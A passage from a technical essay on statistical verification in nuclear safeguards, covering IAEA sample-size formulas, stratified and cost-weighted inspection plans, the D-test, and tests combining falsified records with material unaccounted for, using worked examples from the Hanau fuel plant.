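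The inspector can close this gap with a second, smaller sample, measured with a better instrument. Let γ be the fraction of an item that must be missing before the quick check notices. The operator now needs at least M/(γx) items, so the second sample needs

k = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

If γ is 0.2, the operator has to take 0.4 kg from each of 20 cans, and 22 precise measurements are enough. For a quick check that gives a numerical reading, the IAEA manual suggests setting γ at four times the relative standard deviation of the difference between the two sides' measurements, so a standard deviation of 5 per cent gives a γ of 0.2. This setting is deliberately high, because a γ that is too low would leave some falsifications not covered, while one that is too high makes the second sample larger than necessary.

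Jaech sets out the basis of both formulas in *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode*. The IAEA now distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the declared material is missing, partial defects, where some fraction remains, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Bias defects are the hardest to detect, since even a good instrument may miss them. The IAEA divides the total sample among two or three methods, in what it calls a nested sampling plan, and keeps the number of the most precise measurements as low as possible.

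### Several strata

The formula also assumes that every item in a stratum holds the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that this is seldom quite true and examine how unequal amounts affect the detection probability.

Suppose that half of the 200 cans hold 3 kg and half hold 1 kg. The average is still 2 kg, and an inspector who relies on it still checks 88 cans. But the operator can now collect 8 kg from three heavy cans, which lowers the detection probability from 0.90 to 0.83.

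The inspector can restore it by treating heavy and light cans as separate strata. With M = 8 kg and β = 0.1 in both, the formula gives 58 checks among the heavy cans and 26 among the light ones. The total of 84 is four fewer than before, but it gives better protection because more of the checks are on the cans the operator would prefer.

At first sight the inspector seems to have left a gap. Each sample is large enough to detect the loss of all 8 kg from its own stratum, but the operator may take 5 kg from one and 3 kg from the other, and each sample on its own is then too small. The gap closes when the two samples are taken together. Write N_i, x_i and k_i for the number of items, the amount in each and the number of checks in stratum i. The formula sets

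1 − k_i/N_i = β^(x_i/M)

If the operator takes M_i from the stratum, emptying M_i/x_i items, the probability that the sample from that stratum misses all of them is

β_i = (1 − k_i/N_i)^(M_i/x_i) = β^(M_i/M)

The operator escapes detection only if no sample contains a false record. Multiplying the probabilities for the individual strata adds their exponents, and the amounts M_i sum to M, so the product is exactly β. The inspector therefore finds at least one false record with probability 1 − β, however the operator divides M among the strata.

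The IAEA illustrates this with the fuel plant mentioned above. M is 1,500 kg of uranium and β is 0.05.

| Stratum | Items | Uranium in each | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 kg | 470 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 kg | 475 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.43 kg | 3 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 kg | 15 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 kg | 8 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 kg | 15 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 kg | 8 |

The manual gives three examples of how the operator could collect the 1,500 kg. In one, the operator takes 600 kg from each of the first two strata and the remaining 300 kg from three others. The sample from stratum 4 then has a 0.85 probability of missing the diversion there, but the probability that all the samples miss is only 0.044. For the other two plans, this overall probability is 0.049 and 0.043. All three would be 0.05 if the sample sizes did not have to be rounded to whole numbers of checks.

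Equal risk everywhere removes the operator's reason to prefer one stratum. For an equilibrium, the inspector must also have no reason to move checks from one stratum to another. Suppose the operator picks a single stratum at random, choosing stratum i with probability p_i, and takes all of M from it. One more check in stratum i then lowers the overall non-detection probability by about

p_i × M × β^(1 − x_i/M) / (N_i x_i)

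The inspector cannot do better by moving checks between strata if this amount is the same in every stratum, which happens when p_i is proportional to N_i x_i β^(x_i/M). When single items are small compared with M, β^(x_i/M) is close to one, and the operator chooses each stratum with probability roughly proportional to the amount of material in it. Neither side can then gain by changing strategy alone, apart from the effects of rounding and of approximating the hypergeometric formula.

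The sample size depends as much on what the items contain as on how many there are. *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres, 1983) lists the highly enriched uranium held by the NUKEM fuel plant in Hanau in 1977. The last column below shows the sample sizes that the formula gives for some of the strata, with M = 25 kg of uranium-235 and β = 0.1.

| Material | Items | Uranium-235 in each | Checks |
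|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | 53 | 7.26 kg | 26 |
| Fuel elements for research reactors | 53 | 0.55 kg | 3 |
| Pure metal | 30 | 3.63 kg | 9 |
| Intermediate products | 2,539 | 0.132 kg | 31 |

The first two strata contain the same number of items. An operator could get 25 kg from four hexafluoride items but would have to falsify the records of almost all the fuel elements to get the same amount, so three checks are enough for the fuel elements. In an earlier paper on the same data, Avenhaus and colleagues set sample sizes with attributes formulas because they could not yet work out the best sample sizes for measurements with error when the operator falsifies only some of the records. By 1983 they had solved that problem, and they dropped the attributes formulas because they judged the measurement errors too large to ignore.

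### Unequal costs and a fixed budget

In the game, an inspector with limited time has no reason to make more of the quick checks and fewer of the slow ones, even when the times differ widely. At the Hanau plant, verifying one item took from half a minute for a seal on a fuel element to six minutes for a piece of metal.

If a check in stratum i costs c_i, the inspector compares strata by how much β falls per unit of cost. By the same calculation as above, the inspector has no reason to move effort between strata when p_i is proportional to c_i N_i x_i β^(x_i/M). The operator now chooses strata with expensive checks more often. The inspector's sample sizes still follow the same formula, because any other allocation would give the operator a stratum with a lower risk of detection. According to the IAEA manual, "the cost of inspection plays no role" once M and β are fixed.

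Cost matters when the inspector has a fixed budget C and has to find out what β it will buy. The inspector then solves

C = Σ c_i N_i (1 − β^(x_i/M))

for β, where Σ stands for the sum over all strata. Suppose the first stratum has 200 cans of 2 kg that take one hour each to check, and the second has 100 cans of 1 kg that take three hours each. With M = 8 kg, a β of 0.1 requires 88 checks in the first stratum and 26 in the second, or 166 hours.

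If the inspector has only 83 hours, the best plan is 46 checks in the first stratum and 12 in the second, with a detection probability of about 0.64. Spending all 83 hours on the first stratum, where each can takes less time to check, would raise the detection probability there to almost 0.9 but leave the second stratum unchecked. In equilibrium the operator chooses the second stratum with probability 0.46, although it holds only a fifth of the plutonium. If all checks took the same time, that probability would be about 0.22 for the same β.

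Avenhaus and colleagues derived the same pattern in their 1974 study for the IAEA. The number of checks the inspector makes is proportional to the number of items times the size of the falsification in each, and does not depend on relative costs. The number of items the operator falsifies is proportional to the number of items times the cost of checking one. They used the D-test, with some approximations, rather than attributes sampling, so the agreement suggests that the rule doesn't depend on ignoring measurement error.

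The 1974 study also compares the game with an earlier proposal by Stewart, who chose the sample sizes after estimating how often the operator would falsify in each stratum. In an example with two strata, the operator's optimal choice was far from Stewart's estimate, but the lowest detection probability hardly changed. This suggests that moderate errors in the allocation may reduce the detection probability only slightly, although one example doesn't show that guessing is generally safe.

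The result about allocation also helped the theory gain acceptance. Avenhaus and colleagues recall that researchers at Karlsruhe had applied decision theory to safeguards since 1968, but that people could not agree on numbers for what an operator gains or loses from diversion. This disagreement no longer mattered for this problem once they saw that the best way to divide a given inspection effort does not depend on those numbers.

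### What the IAEA publishes

An inspector who wants to use the formula has to choose M and β. For M, the IAEA uses what it calls a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which no one can exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The values are

- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235)
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level.

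They allow for losses in processing, so they are not the critical masses of a bomb. The 1,500 kg in the manual's example contains 75 kg of uranium-235 if the enrichment is 5 per cent.

The values for M have not changed between the last two editions of the agency's glossary, but the list of detection probabilities has grown. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA gave 90 per cent as the "high" level in use and 20 per cent as the "low" one. The 2022 edition lists three common levels. For the store with 200 cans of plutonium, they require these samples:

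| Level | Detection probability | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 11 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 32 |
| High | 0.9 | 88 |

Raising the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.9 almost triples the work. Whether a probability of 0.2 would deter an operator depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose, which the sample-size formula leaves out. The IAEA also cautions that the actual detection probability can be lower than the chosen level, because the measurement method may fail to identify a defective item in the sample.

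If an inspector checked one of two plutonium strata at the high level and the other at the low level, the operator would take everything from the second and face a detection probability of only 0.2. Different levels make more sense where the materials differ in value to the operator. Low-enriched uranium, for example, needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

The 2022 sample-size rule differs from the old manual's only in rounding M/x up to a whole number, which is the number of items the operator would have to falsify. This is sensible within one stratum, since an operator cannot falsify a fraction of an item, and it makes the samples slightly smaller. In the manual's example of 360 items with 0.375 kg of plutonium each and β = 0.05, it reduces the sample from 48 to 46.

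Across strata, however, rounding can open a small gap. Suppose one stratum has items of 5 kg and another has items of 3 kg, with M = 8 kg and β = 0.1. Under the 2022 rule, the inspector plans for two false items in the first stratum or three in the second. An operator who takes one item from each also gets exactly 8 kg, and escapes with probability

0.1^(1/2) × 0.1^(1/3) = 0.15

rather than 0.1. With the unrounded formula the exponents would be 5/8 and 3/8, which add up to one. The gap matters only where a few items are enough to make up M. Where the operator needs dozens of items, rounding changes almost nothing.

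The old manual also compares its formula with a minimax solution, in which the inspector chooses the samples to minimise the operator's highest possible chance of escape. In that solution the number of checks in each stratum is proportional to the material in it. If T is the total amount in all strata, the total number of checks K follows from

β = (1 − M/T)^K

For the low-enriched uranium plant, this formula gives 479 and 477 checks in the two largest strata, while the manual's formula gives 470 and 475. The two formulas agree in the other five strata. The IAEA concludes that they are equivalent for all practical purposes.

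That is true of the fuel plant, where the operator would have to empty at least 75 items, but not of the plutonium store, where the minimax formula gives 114 checks and 87 are enough. The formula assumes that the inspector might pick the same can twice. The resulting error is negligible when the sample is a few per cent of the items, but here the inspector checks more than two cans in five. For stores with a few large items, N(1 − β^(x/M)) is the better approximation to the equilibrium.

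## Which test is best when the inspector checks only a sample and measures with error?

Suppose the inspector of the 25-drum store has time to measure only ten drums. As before, σ is 1 kg for every paired difference, the errors are independent, and the inspector accepts a false-alarm probability of 0.05. The operator can now escape detection in two ways, but no plan makes full use of both. A false record may fall outside the sample, which favours a few large falsifications, or measurement error may hide it, which favours many small ones.

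To estimate the total overstatement, the inspector adds up the ten differences and scales the sum up to the whole store:

D = (N/k) × (d₁ + … + d_k)

If the operator is honest, D has mean zero and standard deviation Nσ/√k = 7.9 kg, so the D-test raises an alarm when D exceeds 13.0 kg.

### The inspector does not know what the sample contains

The proof for complete checking began with an inspector who knows the operator's plan, and therefore the mean of every difference. With a sample, knowing the plan is not enough. Even if the inspector has learned that the operator overstated r drums by μ each, the ten chosen drums may include none of them, one or several. Let P(i) be the hypergeometric probability that exactly i false records fall into the sample. The detection probability of the D-test is then an average over the possible samples:

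1 − β = Σ P(i) × Φ(iμ/(σ√k) − U(1 − α))

When the operator has falsified some of the records, the distribution of D changes from a normal distribution to a mixture of normal distributions, one for each value of i. If the operator overstates a single drum by 40 kg, D lies near zero in six samples out of ten and near 100 kg in the other four, but almost never near the 40 kg that is missing.

Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, splits the variance of D into a part from sampling the discrepancies and a part from the inspector's measurement errors. For the single false drum, the sampling part has a standard deviation of 49 kg, compared with 7.9 kg for the measurement part. If the operator overstates all 25 drums equally, the sampling part is zero, because every sample contains the same overstatements.

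The mixture also changes the Neyman–Pearson test. Suppose the operator overstates one drum by μ and picks it at random. The likelihood ratio for the k measured differences is

L = (1 − k/N) + (1/N) × Σ exp(μd_j/σ² − μ²/(2σ²))

where the first term covers the possibility that the false record is outside the sample. When μ is 10 kg, an increase in one difference from 6 kg to 7 kg multiplies its term in the sum by about 22,000. The best test then depends almost entirely on the largest difference, much like an item-by-item test. When μ is small compared with σ, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and L rises with the plain sum of the differences, as in the D-test. The best test therefore depends on how the operator divides M, and a saddle point has to settle both at once.

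### Where the D-test is still optimal

In *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, Avenhaus and colleagues also proved that the D-test is optimal when the inspector checks a single record, and they derived the operator's best falsifications for that case.

The reason is simple when all records have the same σ. With one measured difference d, and no understatements allowed, the likelihood ratio rises with d whatever amounts the operator chose. The inspector can do no better than to set a threshold for d, which is what the D-test does when k = 1. The operator knows this and picks the overstatements that minimise the average

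1 − β = (1/N) × [Φ(μ₁/σ − U(1 − α)) + … + Φ(μ_N/σ − U(1 − α))]

For the 25 drums, the operator does better to spread the falsification evenly if it totals less than about 7.3 kg, and to put it all in one record if it totals more. At 10 kg, one check detects the even spread with probability 0.107 and the single false record with probability 0.088, which is barely more than the false-alarm probability.

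Avenhaus and colleagues then applied the results for one check to samples of any size and showed that the D-test remains optimal when the total falsification is low. The likelihood ratio gives the intuition. If all the overstatements are small compared with σ, then for every way of dividing M

L ≈ 1 + M(d₁ + … + d_k)/(Nσ²)

The test does not depend on how the operator divides M. An inspector who knew the division would still add up the differences, so not knowing it is no disadvantage.

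For high totals, they examined the smallest case that their proofs don't cover, two checks out of three records, and found strong numerical evidence that the D-test is no longer optimal. A calculation with M = 6 kg and σ = 1 kg supports this. The operator's best reply to the D-test is to put all 6 kg into one record, which is then detected with probability 0.680. An item-by-item test with the same α guarantees 0.683, so the D-test is not optimal here, but the difference is tiny. With any test, the false record lies outside the sample one time in three, and the inspector can then detect the falsification only through a false alarm.

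### When the operator stops spreading

The switch from small falsifications to large ones matters more than those thousandths. For the store with 25 drums and ten checks, these are the detection probabilities of the D-test when the operator overstates some of the drums by equal amounts:

| Drums overstated | M = 10 kg | M = 40 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
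| 10 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.35 | > 0.99 |

An operator who needs 10 kg should spread the overstatement across drums, although the choice of plan makes little difference, while one who needs 40 kg should put it all in one drum. At about 11.4 kg, the best number of false records drops directly from 25 to one.

Below the switch, measurement error covers a good part of the falsification, and the operator loses that cover by concentrating. Above it, an even spread would push D well past the threshold in every sample. The operator then prefers a gamble in which 60 per cent of samples contain nothing false. An inspector who quadruples the amount of concern from 10 kg to 40 kg gains only 0.08 in guaranteed detection probability, provided that one drum can hide 40 kg. (The drums hold about 50 kg each, so the material is there to take.)

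No other test would do much better than the D-test in this store. As long as the even spread is the operator's best reply, the D-test is the Neyman–Pearson test against it. Once the operator switches away from the even spread, the D-test still guarantees a detection probability of at least 0.42. No test can guarantee more than 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43 against a single large falsification, and only a larger sample can raise that limit.

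### All the records in a class, or only some?

The same choice appears in the study of the Hanau fuel plant, *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*. Avenhaus and colleagues assume in Model A that the operator falsifies every record in a class by the same amount, and in Model B that the operator falsifies only some of them. They apply the D-test to both models, although they proved it optimal only for Model A.

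They treat D as normally distributed in both models. Write σ_D for its standard deviation when the operator is honest, and V for the extra variance that arises because the sample may contain more or fewer false records. Then

1 − β = Φ((M − U(1 − α)σ_D)/√(σ_D² + V))

V is zero in Model A and positive in Model B. If M exceeds the alarm threshold U(1 − α)σ_D, the extra variance makes D more likely to fall below it, so Model B is better for the operator. If M is below the threshold, the extra variance makes an alarm more likely, so Model A is better. The operator should therefore switch models where the detection probability is one half. For the 25 drums, this point is 13.0 kg under the normal approximation, slightly above the 11.4 kg given by the exact mixture.

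Avenhaus and colleagues suggest setting Model A aside if one regards detection probabilities below one half as irrelevant. That view was natural for designers who aimed at 90 or 95 per cent, but it fits less well with the IAEA's present list of detection probabilities, which includes 20 per cent.

The difference between the models can be large. Take M = 35 kg of uranium-235, with α and β both at 0.05. With non-destructive measurements, which read the radiation from an item, the inspector needs 1,230 minutes under Model A and 1,860 under Model B. The gap is much wider with destructive analysis, in which a laboratory analyses the material chemically. The formula, which treats sample sizes as continuous, gives 0.3 of a measurement under Model A and about four under Model B. Under Model A, one very accurate measurement of any item would reveal the falsification, whereas under Model B the inspector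 first has to find a false record.

The division of effort among classes is the same in both models. The number of checks in a class is proportional to

N_i σ_i / √c_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the random error in a paired difference and c_i the cost of a check. The inspector therefore does not have to guess which model the operator follows before dividing the work, only before deciding how much work to do. Costs matter here, unlike in the earlier rule for a fixed size of falsification, because the operator now also adjusts the size of the falsification in each class.

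The solution for Model B has a weakness. It has the operator falsify exactly half of the records in each class. In a single class, however, the extra variance is approximately

V = M²(N − r)/(kr)

which grows as r falls. An operator who can hide larger amounts should falsify fewer than half. The plant data show how much this can matter. Nearly all of the four destructive measurements go to the 30 pieces of pure metal, where the operator is supposed to overstate 15 pieces by 2.25 kg each. Four checks miss all 15 with probability 0.05, as intended. But each piece holds 3.63 kg, so the operator could take 3.5 kg from each of ten pieces and reach 35 kg. Four checks then miss every false record with probability 0.18, and the detection probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82. The guarantee in Model B therefore holds only against operators who follow the half-and-half plan.

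The Hanau study also considers an inspector who uses both kinds of measurement and runs a separate D-test on each set of results. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.05 and the tests are independent, the overall false-alarm probability is 0.0975. The tests are not quite independent when the inspector measures the same item both ways, because the operator's error enters both differences. Avenhaus and colleagues found that they could neglect this dependence unless the amount hidden by fine falsifications was very small.

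### Measuring instruments as yes-or-no detectors

The IAEA has mostly used a different method, in which inspectors measure each sampled item, compare the result with the declared value and classify the item as defective or not. Because each result is yes or no, the formulas of attributes sampling still apply once they allow for the chance that a false record passes the check.

Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set out the calculation. Let δ be the relative standard deviation of the instrument and f the fraction missing from a falsified item, so that f = M/(rx) if the operator takes equal amounts from r items of declared content x. The inspector identifies a defect when the measured value lies more than 3δ below the declared one. For a falsified item this happens with probability

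p = 1 − Φ((3δ − f)/((1 − f)δ))

The factor 1 − f appears because the error is proportional to what is left in the item. The diversion escapes if every false record in the sample passes:

β = Σ P(i) × (1 − p)^i

The IAEA repeats this calculation for many values of r, from a few nearly empty items to a slight shortage in every item, and reports the lowest detection probability. It extends the formula to up to three instruments, each with its own sample. The calculation assumes that all items in a stratum have equal contents, a simplification that Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) examine in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*.

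Bevill and colleagues illustrate the method with invented but representative data for an enrichment plant. One stratum has 500 cylinders with 60 kg of uranium-235 each, and M is 75 kg. The inspector measures 25 cylinders with an instrument whose δ is 15 per cent, 12 with one at 2 per cent, and 7 with one at 0.1 per cent. The formula gives these results for an operator who takes equal amounts from a few cylinders:

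| Cylinders falsified | Fraction missing from each | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.185 |

The quickest instrument identifies a defect reliably only if well over 45 per cent of the material is missing. If the operator takes 42 per cent from each of three cylinders, the instrument cannot reliably detect the loss, and most of the 25 quick measurements are of little use. Falsifying a third record gives the inspector one more chance to select a false one, but the operator gains more from the instrument's weakness. With four or five false records, the inspector's extra chances outweigh that gain.

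The detection probability therefore rises and falls as r changes, and the IAEA has to search for the minimum. The search is harder when it covers several strata. Bevill and colleagues compared 810,000 combinations in the same example and found that an operator who combines about 60 kg of uranium-235 from the enriched cylinders with some depleted uranium faces a detection probability of only 0.112.

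### Adding the D-test to item-by-item checks

When the inspector checks every drum, running both tests guards against a large falsification in a single drum as well as falsification spread evenly across drums. Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, used analysis and simulation to compare three ways to judge the same sample: item by item, by the D-test alone, and by both together.

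In *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), four of them at the IAEA, took up the third option. They proposed keeping the usual checks and adding a D-test for each stratum, because the D-test is better at detecting bias defects, where only a small fraction of each item is missing. They also asked whether inspectors could then take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability.

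Suppose that M is 40 kg in the drum store and that the operator cannot overstate any drum by more than 8 kg without the figure standing out from the normal variation between drums. The inspector checks ten drums. All three procedures keep the overall false-alarm probability at or below 0.05, and the combined procedure allows 0.025 for each of its parts.

| Operator's plan | D-test | Item-by-item test | Both |
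|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drums by 8 kg | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 drums by 8 kg, the other 21 by 0.38 kg | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10 drums by 4 kg | 0.97 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| 1 drum by 8 kg, the other 24 by 1.33 kg | > 0.99 | 0.81 | > 0.99 |
| 25 drums by 1.6 kg | > 0.99 | 0.84 | > 0.99 |

Among these plans, the operator does best with the first against the D-test, the fourth against the item-by-item test, and the second, which mixes large and small falsifications, against the combination of both tests. The lowest detection probabilities are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 respectively, so an inspector who runs both tests gives up very little and avoids the item-by-item test's weakness against the fourth plan.

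The table also shows that adding the D-test allows a smaller sample. An inspector who relies only on the item-by-item test would have to measure about 21 of the 25 drums to detect the even spread with probability 0.92. The reduction is so large because the example has independent errors and M is forty times σ. It would be smaller if the operator had nearly emptied a few items, because detection is then limited by the chance of selecting one of them, which the D-test does not increase.

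An inspector would prefer to take fewer measurements. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes an IAEA tool that searches for combinations of quick measurements and laboratory samples that meet a target at the lowest cost, including inspection time, shipping, laboratory work and disruption to the plant. A D-test needs no extra measurements because it uses the differences the inspector has already recorded.

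It does need a reliable value for σ_D. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations*, give the variance of D for a sample of k items as

N² × (σ_r²/k + σ_s²)

Here too, more measurements reduce only the random part, σ_r²/k, and not the shared part. In the drum store, a correlation of 0.1 between the errors would lower the D-test's probability of detecting an even spread of 10 kg from 0.35 to 0.23. If errors grow with the size of an item, differences in size within the stratum also increase the variance of D. In one example from Burr and colleagues, where contents varied by 50 per cent around their mean, this raised the standard deviation of D by 15 per cent.

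Inspectors often have few earlier paired measurements from which to estimate the two parts. Burr and colleagues simulated how this affects the number of checks planned to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with probability 0.95 and α = 0.05. When the estimates rested on two earlier inspections with two pairs each, the typical error in the planned sample size was about 13 items. It fell to 8 with three inspections and five pairs each, and was still about 6 with five inspections and 100 pairs each, far more than inspectors can usually collect. The alarm threshold also affects the chance of detection. Burr and colleagues' example threshold of three standard deviations of D keeps false alarms near one in 700, but in the drum store it would reduce the probability of detecting an even spread of 10 kg to 0.04.

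## How does the operator choose between false records, unexplained losses and delay?

An operator can report a shortfall honestly instead of falsifying records, and the loss then appears in MUF. The D-test cannot reveal such a loss, because honest records agree with the inspector's measurements. The operator can also combine the two methods, or take the material in portions over several balance periods.

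### One loss, two hiding places

Let M_F be the amount that the operator hides by falsifying records, and M_U the amount left unexplained in MUF. Then

M = M_F + M_U

In the earlier example, 2 kg were missing from a drum that used to hold 10 kg, and the operator listed the drum at either 8 kg or 10 kg. A figure of 9 kg would split the loss. Without measurement error, the three choices give these results:

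| Drum listed at | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 kg | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 kg | 0 | −2 | 2 |

D is negative here because the inspector now gives each paired difference the sign its item has in the balance, which is plus for the opening inventory and receipts and minus for shipments and the closing inventory. Overstating the closing inventory by M_F therefore lowers D by M_F. The last column is the balance after the inspector corrects the operator's figures, and its expected value is M however the operator splits the loss.

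Let σ_MUF and σ_D be the standard deviations of MUF and D when the operator is honest. The operator's measurement errors enter both figures and partly cancel in the difference, so MUF − D has variance σ_D² − σ_MUF². A test that raises an alarm when MUF − D is too large has the detection probability

1 − β = Φ(M/√(σ_D² − σ_MUF²) − U(1 − α))

for every split.

MUF and MUF − D are also uncorrelated, and with normal errors this makes them independent. An inspector who knew the split could therefore use the evidence from both. In the notation of the saddle-point proof, the quantity that measures how easily this inspector detects the diversion is

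G² = M²/(σ_D² − σ_MUF²) + M_U²/σ_MUF²

Any loss the operator leaves in MUF increases G, so the operator's best plan is to hide the whole loss in false records, which makes M_U zero. MUF alone then contains no evidence of the loss, and the best test uses only MUF − D. Avenhaus and colleagues proved this for an operator who falsifies every record in a stratum by the same amount.

They also warn that the inspector cannot ignore MUF, even though the operator's best plan leaves nothing in it. If the inspector tested only D, the operator would leave the whole loss in MUF, and an alarm would be no more likely than with an honest operator.

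### The accounts of the Hanau plant

Avenhaus and colleagues applied this theory to the Hanau fuel plant's balance from October 1977 to April 1978. The plant opened with 1,334.5 kg of uranium-235, received 231.2 kg, shipped 118.2 kg and closed with 1,447.5 kg. In these slightly adjusted figures, MUF is exactly zero, as it might be in an honest operator's report and would be in a careful falsifier's.

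The standard deviation of MUF was about 2.9 kg. Waste and scrap held less than 1 per cent of the uranium-235 in the inventories but contributed more than half of the variance, because the plant's measurements of their uranium content had a standard deviation of about 20 per cent. With α = 0.05, a test of MUF raises an alarm above about 4.7 kg and detects an unexplained loss of about 9.5 kg with probability 0.95.

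Avenhaus and colleagues used attributes sampling to choose the sample sizes for verifying the inventories. The table gives the number of checks needed at the closing inventory to detect the falsification of 2.5 kg or 12.5 kg with probability 0.95.

| Stratum | Items | Checks for 2.5 kg | Checks for 12.5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Fuel elements for research reactors | 131 | 46 | 10 |
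| Fuel for high-temperature reactors (batches) | 404 | 404 | 98 |
| Fuel plates | 2,452 | 56 | 12 |
| Pure metal | 38 | 38 | 29 |
| Intermediate products | 6,050 | 521 | 104 |
| Waste and scrap | 64 | 9 | 2 |
| Total time | | 4,031 minutes | 1,086 minutes |

For 0.5 kg, the inspector would need 17,713.5 minutes, or almost 300 hours. These plans guard against an operator who falsifies a few records by each item's full content. If the operator instead slightly overstates every record in a stratum, one measurement per stratum, or two for the high-temperature fuel, gives a σ_D of about 7.3 kg.

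With that σ_D, the formula for MUF − D gives a detection probability of 0.19 for a total of 5 kg and 0.98 for 25 kg. These totals include falsifications at both the opening and the closing inventory. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that the operator must keep the two consistent and so can remove only half of the amount falsified. If the operator uses only false records to hide the removal, a total of 25 kg corresponds to 12.5 kg of missing uranium-235.

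### Separate tests or one combined test

The inspector can also test D and MUF separately and raise an alarm if either test does. The combined false-alarm probability must then stay at α. Avenhaus and colleagues derived the division of α between the two tests that best protects against the operator's best split. In their model, this division does not depend on M. With the variances from Hanau, about three quarters of α goes to the D-test.

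For M = 10 kg and α = 0.05, the plant's variances give these detection probabilities:

| Hidden in records | Left in MUF | MUF test alone | Separate tests | MUF − D | Best test with the split known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 10 kg | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 5 kg | 5 kg | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 8 kg | 2 kg | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 kg | 0 kg | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

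The operator's best split depends on the test. If the inspector tests only MUF, the operator does best to hide the whole loss in false records. Against separate tests of MUF and D, the operator does best to hide about 8 kg in the records and leave about 2 kg unexplained, so that neither figure stands out. A single test on MUF − D removes the advantage of splitting and guarantees a detection probability of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the separate tests.

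However, the separate tests do better than the combined statistic when the operator leaves the whole loss in MUF. They detect it with probability 0.90, while the combined statistic detects it with probability 0.44. MUF − D includes the inspector's measurement and sampling errors, which hide a loss that would have been clear from the operator's own balance.

How much this matters depends on how precise D is. If the variance of D is more than twice that of MUF, separate tests detect some splits more easily than the combined test does. At Hanau, the variance of D was more than six times that of MUF. If the variance of D is less than twice that of MUF, MUF − D is more precise than MUF, and Avenhaus and colleagues found only examples in which the combined test was better. They left open whether this is always so.

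They also give practical arguments for both methods. The operator's systematic error cancels out of MUF − D, so the inspector does not have to estimate it. Otherwise, the operator might overstate this error to make a large MUF look normal, and the inspector would find the claim hard to refute. On the other hand, operators sometimes test MUF for their own purposes. If the inspector tests a different balance for the same period, the two may reach contradictory conclusions and need a complicated procedure to resolve them.

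The proof that MUF − D is best against full falsification does not cover an operator who falsifies only some records in a stratum. For that case, Avenhaus and colleagues treated D as approximately normal. With M = 5 kg, their formula gives a detection probability of 0.23 for about 7,480 minutes of checks and a higher one, 0.42, for only 66 minutes. Because M is below the alarm threshold, extra variance again raises the calculated probability, and they conclude that the procedure is unreliable when M is small compared with the measurement and sampling errors. The normal approximation is also doubtful here. A few checks among thousands of items will usually find no false record, so the true detection probability with 66 minutes is probably close to α.

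### Spreading the loss over several periods

So far the operator has had a single balance to deceive. Over a longer time, the operator can take a small amount in each period, so that no single MUF looks suspicious. Let I_i be the measured inventory at the end of period i, and F_i the receipts minus the shipments during that period. Then

MUF_i = I_(i−1) + F_i − I_i

and over n periods the sum is

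MUF_1 + … + MUF_n = I_0 + F_1 + … + F_n − I_n

Each intermediate inventory closes one balance and opens the next, so it cancels when the MUFs for all the periods are added. The sum is the MUF that the inspector would have calculated if nobody had taken stock between the first and last inventories.

If early detection has no value and the operator fixes the whole plan in advance, the best test uses only this cumulative MUF. Avenhaus and Zamir give the theorem, and its proof is the saddle-point argument for correlated records with balances in place of records. The operator takes from each period an amount proportional to the covariance between that period's MUF and the total. If the errors in inventories and flows are independent, the covariance is

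- var(I_0) + var(F_1) for the first period
- var(F_i) for a period in the middle
- var(F_n) + var(I_n) for the last period.

None of these is negative, so a stocktaking shared between periods does not by itself stop the sum from being the best test. If the flows are measured equally well, the operator takes more in the first and last periods, because errors in the opening and closing inventories remain in the total and help hide the loss.

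Discarding the intermediate inventories may seem wasteful. What they add is information about when material went missing, and this helps the inspector only if the operator chooses the timing badly. Suppose each inventory has a standard deviation of 2 kg and each period's flow one of 1 kg, and the operator wants 8 kg over two periods. With α = 0.05, the detection probabilities are:

| Taken in each period | Separate test for each MUF | Cumulative MUF | Best test with the plan known |
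|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg and 0 kg | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 4 kg and 4 kg | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If the operator takes everything in the first period, an inspector who knows this can use the intermediate inventory to raise the detection probability from 0.81 to 0.91. If the operator takes equal amounts in each period, the intermediate inventory does not help even an inspector who knows the plan. An inspector who still tests each period separately has a much lower chance of detecting the loss.

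### The cost of finding out early

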